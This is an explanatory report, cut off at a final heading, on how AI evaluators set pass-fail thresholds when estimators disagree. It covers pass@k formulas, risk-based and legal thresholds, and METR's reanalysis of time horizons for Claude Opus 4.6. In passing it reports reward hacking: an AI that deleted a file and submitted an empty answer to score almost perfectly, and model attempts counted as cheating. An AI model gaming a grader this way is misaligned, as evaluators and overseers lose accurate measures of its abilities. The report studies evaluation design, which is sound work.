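# Setting pass-fail thresholds for AI evaluations when estimators of the same quantity disagree

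## What is a pass-fail threshold, and why do estimators disagree?

AI developers and outside evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities and for failures, and many of these tests end in a yes-or-no verdict. The evaluator compares a measured value, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completes, with a fixed number called the threshold. If the value falls on the wrong side, the developer must add safeguards, delay a release or at least hold a review. But the same test data can yield several defensible values. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. Its estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

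### From test data to safeguard

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) derive a threshold from a decision, such as whether to release a model. The decision determines which threats matter. Each threat depends on some capability that attackers lack without the model, and the threshold is the level at which that capability becomes dangerous. In their running example, software developers who know little about security could use a model to attack the power plant or similar site where they work. They set the threshold at a model whose code spreads through the site's network and causes damage 10% of the time.

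The evaluator first collects results on proxy tasks. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, these tasks include tests of what a model knows, tasks it carries out as an agent, and trials of how much it helps people with something difficult. The evaluator then computes a value from the results and compares it with the threshold to reach a verdict, which determines the safeguard. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, presents this last step as a table in a later version of its safety policy, listing capability thresholds beside the mitigations it plans for each.

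Statistics has separate words for three things that people often call "the score". The estimand is the quantity one wants to know, here the true rate at which the model's code does damage. An estimator is a procedure that turns test data into a value for the estimand, and an estimate is the value it gives on one set of data. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, ask that a complete definition of an estimand specify the population of cases, how the data are gathered and cleaned, the metric, and how the measurements are combined into one number. A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that, if its assumptions hold, captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%.

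In this report, a pass is a verdict that the model is on the side of the threshold where it needs no further safeguard. A false pass is a pass given to a model whose true value is on the dangerous side, and a false alarm is a failing verdict on a model that is actually on the safe side. A false pass lets a dangerous model through. Gekker and colleagues point out that a false alarm restricts a useful model and can erode trust in the test by the time a real danger appears.

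Many dangerous-capability tests are rule-out evaluations, meaning that a poor result is taken as evidence that the capability is absent, while a good result is much weaker evidence that it is present. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Righetti's argument that a model unable to answer questions about biology is unlikely to help a novice build a bioweapon, but one that can answer them may still be of no help. (Righetti uses "pass" to mean doing well on the test, the opposite of its meaning here.) Under a policy version since superseded, Anthropic could rule out a dangerous level of autonomous AI research by testing for a lesser ability that a model would reach first. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model needed them, although it had not determined that the model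 did.

Gekker and colleagues also require that experts looking at the results should be able to agree on whether the model exceeds the threshold. They want disputes settled while the test is being designed. A clearly worded threshold does not guarantee agreement, because experts can accept the same threshold and data and still compute defensible estimates that straddle the threshold, with some above it and some below.

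### One success in ten attempts

Suppose an attacker could have a model try a harmful task five times, and a single success would be enough to cause the harm. The quantity to estimate is the chance of at least one success in five tries, and the threshold is 45%. An evaluator gives the model ten attempts, and it succeeds once.

The obvious estimator assumes that the five tries are independent and that each succeeds at the observed rate of 10%. All five then fail with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the estimated chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.59 = 41%, and the model passes.

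Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used another estimator for the same quantity, which they call pass@k: the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With n attempts on record, of which c succeeded, their estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. (If fewer than k attempts failed, the estimate is 1.) Here n is 10, c is 1 and k is 5, which gives 1 − C(9, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 126/252 = 50%. The model fails.

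The two formulas differ in how they reuse the ten attempts. The plug-in formula in effect draws an attempt at random, puts it back and draws again, five times over, so that it can draw the same failure more than once. Chen and colleagues' formula draws five different attempts, and exactly half of all possible sets of five include the one success. With ten attempts on record the two estimators can take only a few values:

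| Successes in 10 | Plug-in estimate | Pass@k estimate | Verdicts at a 45% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | pass, pass |
| 1 | 41% | 50% | pass, fail |
| 2 | 67% | 78% | fail, fail |
| 3 | 83% | 92% | fail, fail |

An evaluator who picks a formula is therefore deciding, perhaps without noticing, whether to tolerate one success in ten or none.

### What unbiasedness promises

Chen and colleagues recommend their estimator because it is unbiased, meaning that if one repeated the test many times, with ten fresh attempts each time, the average of the estimates would equal the true value. The plug-in estimator is too low on average because the chance of at least one success rises steeply with the success rate at first and then flattens. An unlucky set of attempts therefore lowers the estimate more than an equally lucky set raises it. For a model with a true success rate of 10%, the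 correct answer is 41%, but the plug-in estimates average about 35%.

This matters when people compare models. Chen and colleagues note that plug-in scores can look better merely because someone drew more samples, and that they are still slightly too low even when n is more than five times k. Both estimators are still consistent, meaning that each approaches the true value as the number of attempts grows. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists when the evaluator has fewer than k attempts.

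Unbiasedness means that a formula's estimates would average out to the true value over many hypothetical repetitions of the test. It doesn't guarantee that the unbiased estimate of 50% is nearer the truth for this model than the plug-in estimate of 41%, or that the unbiased formula gives the right verdict more often. The model with a true success rate of 10% has a 41% chance of at least one success in five tries, which puts it on the safe side. The unbiased formula fails the model if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so it gives a false alarm 65% of the time. The plug-in formula fails the model only if it succeeds at least twice, so it gives a false alarm 26% of the time. If the true success rate is 15% instead, the chance of a success in five tries is 56% and the model belongs on the dangerous side. The unbiased formula then gives a false pass 20% of the time, compared with 54%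 for the plug-in formula. Someone who fears false passes has a reason to prefer the unbiased formula here because it gives higher estimates, not because it is unbiased.

An experiment by Binette and Reiter shows that an estimator can be accurate on average and still usually pick the wrong model. They repeated the following procedure 50,000 times: draw 2,000 Californian census districts at random, train a linear model and a decision tree to predict house prices, and estimate each model's error by cross-validation, which tests a model on examples held out from its training. The average estimates of squared error were almost exactly right, at 4.00 against a true 4.02 for the linear model and 0.553 against 0.553 for the tree. Yet in 75% of the repetitions, cross-validation gave the linear model the lower error, though it was much worse than the tree. A few districts have extreme features, and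 for some of those the linear model predicted prices in the negative millions. Presumably most samples missed these districts and made the linear model look good, while the rare samples that included one produced errors large enough to bring the average close to the true value.

### Four sources of disagreement

Estimates can differ because of sampling noise, different statistical models, different rules for scoring or excluding attempts, or an unstated change in the quantity being estimated. An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for sampling noise.

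Ten new attempts by the same model could give a different count. With a true success rate of 10%, the model fails all ten attempts 35% of the time, succeeds once 39% of the time and succeeds more than once 26% of the time. The confidence interval describes this variation. For one success in ten, the standard exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0.3% to 44.5%, which puts the chance of a success in five tries anywhere between 1% and 95%. The estimates of 41% and 50% both lie well inside that range. The two formulas differ because the sample is small. For 10 successes in 100 attempts they give 41.0% and 41.6%, and the model passes either way. More data therefore resolves this kind of disagreement, although slowly if the true value is close to the threshold. Even 100 successes in 1,000 attempts leave an interval from about 35% to 47% for the chance of a success in five tries.

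More attempts do not correct a wrong statistical model. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical set of three tasks, on which a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.1%, 70% and 90%. Suppose the estimand is the chance of at least one success in five tries, averaged over the three tasks, and the threshold is 80%. An analyst who pools all attempts finds a success rate of 53% and concludes that five tries succeed 98% of the time, which is above the threshold. An analyst who treats each task separately gets 67%, which is below it, because five tries are almost certain to fail on the first task and almost certain to succeed on each of the others. The pooled analysis assumes that all tasks are equally hard, and its confidence interval is calculated under that assumption, so it narrows around 98% as attempts accumulate. The extra attempts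 can reveal that the assumption is wrong if someone examines the results task by task.

Both pass@k formulas also assume that attempts are independent. The search method in the same paper produces its attempts jointly in one run, so the researchers say the usual estimator may be slightly biased for them, but they do not expect a large effect. Richer models can help when questions differ in difficulty. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) fitted regression models that give each question its own difficulty. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, such models often give narrower intervals than simpler methods. The added precision depends on further assumptions, some of which the analyst can check against the data.

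The analyst also has to decide which attempts count. Gekker and colleagues mention a debugging task in which the score depended on matching the content of a certain file. The AI system deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and received an almost perfect score. Suppose that 1,000 attempts at the five-try task produce 120 apparent successes, 40 of which exploited a similar flaw. Counting those 40 as successes gives an estimate of 47%, above the 45% threshold. Counting them as failures gives 34%, and discarding them gives 35%. Each estimate has its own confidence interval, which describes how the estimate would vary if the test were repeated under the same rule but doesn't reflect the choice of rule. Running 10,000 attempts with the same rates would not change the three estimates.

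The choice of score depends on the threat. Gekker and colleagues think it can be right to score only complete success when the concern is a model causing harm on its own. When the concern is a model helping a human attacker, they prefer the share of sub-tasks it solves, since the attacker could finish the rest.

Under Binette and Reiter's definition, a scoring rule that the evaluator states in advance is part of the estimand. Problems arise when the rule changes the estimand and nobody says so. They give an example from their own field, a system that groups patents by inventor. Annotators prepared the correct answers by starting from the system's own groupings and fixing the errors they noticed, so the score measured how far the system was from a corrected copy of its own output. That is useful for improving the system, but it is not the system's accuracy, and more annotation by the same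 method would not have measured accuracy either.

Two different estimands can have the same point estimate. NIST separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The average score may estimate both, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it must allow for the choice of questions. If a model passes only when its whole interval lies below the threshold, it can pass on benchmark accuracy and fail on generalized accuracy with the same answers. Running the same questions repeatedly narrows the interval for benchmark accuracy toward zero width, but it cannot remove the uncertainty about how the model would do on other questions.

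Evaluators can also use a formula's name for a different quantity. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluators who apply the pass@k formula to a single program, with n as the number of test cases. The result is still between 0 and 1, but it no longer measures the chance of success in repeated attempts.

A switch from one estimand to another is easier to miss in trials with human participants. Suppose one group of novices gets access to a model and another does not. Access raises the success rate by 6 percentage points, but only 60% of those with access ever use the model. The effect of offering access is 6 points. If access makes no difference to people who never use the model, the effect on those who do is 6/0.6 = 10 points. These effects fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 8 points, and recruiting more participants would make both estimates more precise without removing the difference.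 *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore asks researchers to fix the estimand before they collect data, and ranks the freedom to switch between such effects afterwards among the most consequential they have. Which effect to compare with the threshold depends on how the threshold was set.

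## Where does the threshold's number come from?

Developers and regulators mainly derive thresholds from the level of risk they will tolerate, what human experts can do, the past rate of AI progress, or a figure that legislators have chosen. In each case, the number suits one method of measuring the model, so switching methods can change whether the same model passes.

### From tolerable risk

In some industries, regulators start by limiting the probability of harm. US aviation guidance limits the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite both industries' limits as examples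 of what they call risk thresholds.

One proposal is to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds for AI. A company, or ideally a regulator, first decides how much risk is acceptable, for instance by how many percentage points an AI system may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Analysts then build a risk model, a map of the steps by which the system's abilities could lead to that harm. They use the model to identify the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back within the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold.

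Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit written down beforehand makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that whatever risk its new model poses is acceptable. But AI risks are extremely hard to estimate, and a company that must stay below a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them, and they advise companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk.

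Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, build a risk model of this sort for cybercrime. For each of ten kinds of attack they calculate

expected harm per year = attempts × probability of success × harm per success,

and then add up the extra harm due to AI. One of the ten is ransomware against large companies. They assume that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 5,000 extra attempts a year, and that each success does $4 million of harm. If every attempt succeeded, the extra harm would be $20 billion. They compare their totals with a reference figure of $1 billion a year, which they borrow from a Californian law about single incidents. Anterola and colleagues do not turn these figures into a capability threshold, but the arithmetic is short. If society tolerated $1 billion of extra harm from this kind of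 attack alone, the threshold would be a success rate of 1/20, or 5%.

That 5% depends on how much damage cybercrime does. All the dollar amounts in the model scale with an estimate of global cybercrime damage, about $500 billion a year with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion.

| Assumed cybercrime damage per year | Success rate at which the extra harm reaches $1 billion |
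|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 2.5% |
| $500 billion | 5% |
| $100 billion | 25% |
| $16.6 billion | not reached even if every attempt succeeds |

The $500 billion and $16.6 billion figures measure different things. The $500 billion covers direct losses worldwide, reported or not, plus the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence. The $16.6 billion covers losses that people reported to a single US agency, and Anterola and colleagues treat it as a lower bound, not as a possible baseline.

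The model's success rate is uncertain too. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts (60%), while multiplying assumed probabilities for each phase of such an attack gives 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues describe these as two estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. Both estimates exceed the 5% threshold that results from the $500 billion baseline, but only the 60% estimate exceeds the 25% threshold that results from the $100 billion baseline.

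The remaining inputs have less evidence behind them. Anterola and colleagues call the numbers of attempts, the success rates and the effects of restricting access their own illustrative priors, and they chose the baseline figures for the ten attacks to add up to $500 billion. Most of this uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion that public access to a model like Mythos Preview causes more than $1 billion of extra harm. The estimate runs from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion across the whole interval for the baseline. If the developer admits only vetted customers, the range falls to between $0.06 billion and $0.63 billion. But that result depends on how well vetting keeps attackers out. If vetting let through twice as much harm as Anterola and colleagues assume, the top of the range would exceed $1 billion.

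The lowest threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose for cyberattacks does not depend on the dollar figures. A model crosses it by completing the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, which no model had done before 2026. To keep one lucky attempt from deciding the verdict, they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero. But a single success puts the lower end above zero, so this requirement adds nothing.

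They could not derive a threshold for biological weapons because sophisticated attacks are so rare that no record exists for checking estimates of the number of attempts, the success rate or the number of casualties.

### From human performance

A developer can set a threshold without estimating harm by asking how long a skilled person would need to match the model's result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes such thresholds for automated AI research, matching scores on a set of tasks to hours of human work. In one task, the model must speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. A fourfold speed-up counts as 1 hour of expert work, a 200-fold one as 8 hours and a 300-fold one as 40 hours.

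The tasks served as rule-out evaluations, but Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up. It also beat the 40-hour mark on a forecasting task, although on a compiler-writing task it solved only 77% of the hard tests, short of the 90% that represents 40 hours. Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer provided evidence that its models fell short of the dangerous level. It reported the scores only for comparison with older models, not as part of its decision.

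Anthropic still judged that Mythos Preview was on the safe side, mainly because staff who used it every day did not think it was close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic called this a qualitative judgement whose basis is hard to explain. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Thresholds based on human performance are useful while models remain below them, but they provide no new number once models pass the best human results.

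They are also sensitive to how the evaluator runs the test. At the top of the kernel task's scale, raising the speed-up from 200 to 300 times multiplies the equivalent human time by five. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, reached 190 times with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work) and 427 times with an experimental one. The first result is equivalent to less than 8 hours of expert work, and the second to more than 40. Extra attempts can also raise the score but cannot lower it, because the score is the best speed-up the model finds.

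### From a historical trend

Some dangers have neither a harm model nor a human standard. Anterola and colleagues consider a harm model infeasible for automated AI research because nothing like it has happened before, so they propose a threshold of five times the historical rate of progress, sustained for three months. To set such a threshold, an analyst chooses a measure with several years of scores, fits a trend to a past period and multiplies the trend's slope by the chosen factor.

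Whether a developer crosses a threshold can depend on the period used as the baseline. Suppose a capability score rises by 10 points in the first year, then by 20, 40 and 80 in the next three. Progress is never more than twice as fast as in the year before, so it would never reach a fivefold threshold. Compared with the first year, though, it is eight times as fast by the fourth. Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed period for this reason, but they accept either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. If the score rose by 10 points a year over the longer period and 15 in 2024, a fivefold threshold would be 50 or 75 points a year. A developer improving by 60 points a year would cross the first threshold but not the second.

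A trend can show that progress is unusual but not how much acceleration is dangerous, so the threshold multiple has to come from another source. Anterola and colleagues took theirs from the wording of companies' existing policies.

### From law

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If a model's training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the law presumes that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and its provider has extra duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. The provider may argue that its model is an exception but must supply the evidence. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI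 models, block market access* (2026).

Koessler and colleagues call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk. They still recommend it as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer examination, because developers can measure it easily and forecast it before training.

The law fixes the number but leaves the estimator largely to the company. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) lets providers use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the estimate they report. They must document the method, the assumptions and the uncertainty. The guidelines describe two common approaches. One multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the average share of that speed actually used:

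C = N × L × H × U.

The other works from the model's design. For some large language models it is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data.

For a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, the design formula gives 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. Suppose the developer trained it for 19 days on 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and estimates that the chips ran at 40% of that speed. The hardware formula then gives 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold. The two results differ by only 8%, well within the permitted margin, but only the second would require the developer to notify the Commission. The formulas would agree if the developer estimated 37% instead of 40%.

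With a 30% margin of error, a reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could correspond to a true value on either side of the threshold. Under the guidelines, providers need not add the margin to their estimates before comparing them with the threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks if its estimate meets the threshold, and must keep monitoring its compute if it does not.

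The Commission is more specific about which compute counts. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out compute spent on evaluations, failed experiments and training a larger model from which it distils a smaller one. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that no list could be complete, because training methods change too quickly.

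A number in a statute can also fall behind the technology. By July 2025 a significant number of providers had developed models above 10²⁵ FLOP, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The AI Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold or add other criteria without new primary legislation.

### A threshold is calibrated to an estimator

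Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a time horizon of 10 hours. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The evaluator estimates a model's time horizon at 10.5 hours, so the model fails. The evaluator then improves its statistical method, and the same test data now give an estimate of 8.4 hours. The model passes, although neither its behaviour nor the written threshold has changed. A drop of this size is realistic, since a correction METR made in March 2026 cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

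The developer can keep the threshold at 10 hours. If the new method lowers every estimate by 20%, keeping the threshold has the same effect as raising it to 12.5 hours under the old method. This makes sense if the number came from outside the measurement, for example if analysts studied a particular attack and found that its hardest step takes a skilled person 10 hours. If the new method is also more accurate, the original failure was probably a false alarm and the pass corrects it. Anthropic did something similar after it found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context when some could handle a million. It retested Claude Opus 4.6 and compared the corrected scores with the same thresholds. That was reasonable because the bug did not affect how long a human would need for the tasks.

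Rescaling is better if the threshold came from measurements of other models. Suppose the developer chose 10 hours because an earlier model, which experts already considered worrying, had scored exactly that. The threshold then means "as capable as that model", so the developer should measure the earlier model again with the revised method. If it now scores 8 hours, the threshold becomes 8 hours and the new model, at 8.4, still fails. But the revised method may not change every model's score by the same proportion. If the earlier model falls only to 9 hours, the new one passes, because the revised method has reversed their order. A general conversion factor of 0.8 would have set the threshold at 8 hours and failed the new model.

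Re-deriving the threshold means using the new method to work out again which value corresponds to unacceptable risk. This is right when the revision casts doubt on the reasoning behind the old number, or when the evaluator replaces the tasks as well as the statistical method. It takes time and requires the original derivation, which many developers never published. Anterola and colleagues complain that companies have set thresholds ad hoc with limited justification. Re-deriving also invites the motivated reasoning that Koessler and colleagues fear, since anyone who knows that the model's estimate is 8.4 hours can see which new thresholds would let the model pass. People who have not seen that estimate should therefore re-derive the threshold.

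### Fixing both in advance

These difficulties are a reason to choose the number and the estimator together when designing the test. Anterola and colleagues ask evaluators of cyberattack capability to fix the number of attempts, the software around the model and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The budget matters because the models they cite got up to 59% further when it rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never completes the attack within 100 million tokens might do so with more. Without a stated budget, a developer could keep the threshold and get a pass by allowing the model fewer tokens.

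However, early choices can prove wrong. Anthropic should not have to preserve a software bug because it was part of the original procedure. Its kernel task also shows how an estimator specified in advance can mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 190-times speedup with the standard scaffold, below the 8-hour mark, but could exceed the 40-hour mark with the experimental scaffold. For a rule-out evaluation, the higher score is the better evidence. The European Commission changed its proposed compute threshold for deciding which models count as general-purpose before it took effect. It set the threshold at 10²³ FLOP after a consultation because some of its reference examples were research models by non-commercial groups.

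A developer can respond by not committing to specific tests. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 3.2 of Anthropic's safety policy no longer names in advance the evaluations that would show a model has crossed its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. This keeps Anthropic from being tied to obsolete tests, but it now chooses the evidence when it already has a model to release.

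It seems better to fix the number, the estimator, and the procedure for revising them in advance. The procedure could let a developer correct errors at any time, provided it publishes a reason, remeasures older models, and reports results under both methods. In the time-horizon example, the developer would have to report both 10.5 hours and 8.4 hours and explain why the threshold stayed at 10 or moved to 8.

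## Why does one model get several time horizons?

METR's published time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. In March 2026, METR reanalysed the same test results in other reasonable ways and got estimates as low as 5 hours. A developer with a threshold of 10 hours could have used those results to justify either passing or failing the model.

### From test results to a horizon

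*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR researchers, introduced the method, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. The 12-hour figure comes from a suite called Time Horizon 1.1. Its 228 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no successful time, a researcher estimates the length. When METR introduced the suite in January 2026, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

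The AI model then attempts every task several times, typically eight, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the human time, and h and β are fitted separately for each AI model. The curve passes through 50% at task length h, and its slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

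METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It groups the tasks by similarity into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The 50% time horizon is simply h. For any other probability p, rearranging the curve gives

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

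For Opus 4.6, h is 719 minutes. At 80% the term in brackets is 1/4, so a slope of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of 719 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 71 minutes. A slope of 0.8 with the same h would give about 127 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that reproduces figures from METR's data file, lists the published value as about 70 minutes, so the fitted slope must be close to 0.6.

The 80% horizon is therefore a second value read from the same two-parameter curve. One of the method's main authors acknowledges in a note for METR that the 80% horizon began as an afterthought, and that better results on hard tasks can lower it. He would prefer a more flexible curve, but the suite has too few tasks to fit many more parameters.

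A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If someone derives a threshold from a particular attack whose hardest step takes a person two hours, a model with a two-hour horizon may be able to do that step every time or never.

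METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the test by resampling the data. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve to each new set. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval, which runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability.

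### METR's reanalysis of Claude Opus 4.6

The reanalysis followed the discovery of the error behind METR's 20% correction of March 2026. While searching for the most probable h and β, METR's software had also been subtracting a penalty proportional to β². This technique, called regularization, discourages extreme fits, but here it made every curve slightly too flat. That raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered 80% horizons.

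The shape of the curve is a matter of judgement, unlike a mistake, which has one right correction. METR tried about ten alternatives. One caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, since even people occasionally fail trivial tasks. Another uses a Weibull curve, which treats a failure like a death in a survival study. Gus Hamilton, an outside analyst, had also fitted this curve to METR's data. Others smooth the success rates directly, without assuming a formula. For Opus 4.6, the horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Estimates for other models varied less because their horizons were further from the end of the task suite.

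METR tested each curve by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the results it had left out. A logistic curve with a single slope for all AI models had the lowest error on both measures. Apparently the suite is too small to estimate a separate slope for each model without adding more noise than information. This is good evidence for a common slope in general, but weaker evidence about Opus 4.6, since the comparison averages over all models and task lengths and includes few long tasks.

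METR also refitted the standard curve to only the private tasks, about 85% of the suite, because a developer could have trained a model on the public ones. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. On four of them, its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in no more than half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public tasks from the suite, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. The private-only estimate may therefore correct for contamination that didn't happen. Because every RE-Bench task is public, it also excludes a whole type of work at which Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good.

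Errors in the human times also affect the horizon. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to be among the longest. A model that solves a task recorded as 20 hours may have solved a 10-hour one, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

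METR estimated the size of this effect with SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It added extra random error to the task lengths, 200 times at each of several levels, and recorded how the average horizon grew with the amount of error. It then extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks. The extrapolation is fragile, because adding as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR could not rule out any true reduction from 0 to 60%. A cruder check, which capped every task at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

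These are some of the results for Opus 4.6. METR published the noise-corrected values and the percentage change the correction made. The values marked "about" were calculated from those percentages.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Common slope, all tasks | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
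| Standard curve, noise-corrected | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Common slope, noise-corrected | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks, noise-corrected | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |
| 99.5% ceiling, private tasks, noise-corrected | 5 h 9 min | 1 h 11 min |

With a 10-hour threshold on the 50% horizon, the model fails only under the standard analysis, which gives the highest estimate in this table. The standard analysis is therefore the cautious choice for someone worried about a false pass. At 80%, however, most of the alternatives give higher estimates than the standard analysis. A developer who keeps the standard analysis but moves from a 50% to an 80% threshold because high reliability sounds stricter could therefore end up with an estimate that is less cautious than most of the alternatives.

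### How a better model can get a shorter horizon

A more basic problem is that a model's estimated 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. In one experiment, METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

The cause is that AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and a steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures. The published horizons imply a slope of about 0.6 for the real results and a little over 0.9 for the altered ones. On a one-minute task, the shallow curve gives Opus 4.6 about a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and the steep curve less than 1 in 300. Each failure on such a task therefore favors the shallow curve by a factor of six or more, before applying METR's weights, so a few failures are enough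 to flatten the fit.

Flattening the curve also raises its predictions for long tasks. The two curves cross at a little over five hours, where both predict about 62% success. The flatter curve is lower for shorter tasks, because it has to fit the careless failures, and higher for longer ones. At 20 hours it predicts 42% success, against 32% for the steep curve, although the results on long tasks are identical. More long tasks would constrain that part of the curve, but the suite has none over 30 hours. METR found a large effect only for Opus 4.6, the model whose time horizon is closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

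Doing better on a task should never turn a model's fail into a pass. But at a threshold of 10 hours, the real Opus 4.6 fails and the improved version passes. A developer could therefore avoid a safeguard by training its model to stop making careless errors, even though a more reliable model is, if anything, more dangerous.

Fixing the slope in advance removes the problem. With β held constant, the best-fitting h makes the weighted number of successes predicted by the curve equal the number observed, so one more success has to raise h. The slope would have to come from earlier models, because a new model's results could otherwise still alter it slightly. The drawback is that the 80% horizon becomes a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, about a fifth with METR's common slope, and so can't show that one model is more dependable than another. Since the common slope also predicted best in METR's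 own comparison, it looks like the better estimator for a pass-fail decision. But it lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over 8, so anyone who adopts it has to decide what to do with thresholds chosen under the old method.

### Which tasks, and whose time?

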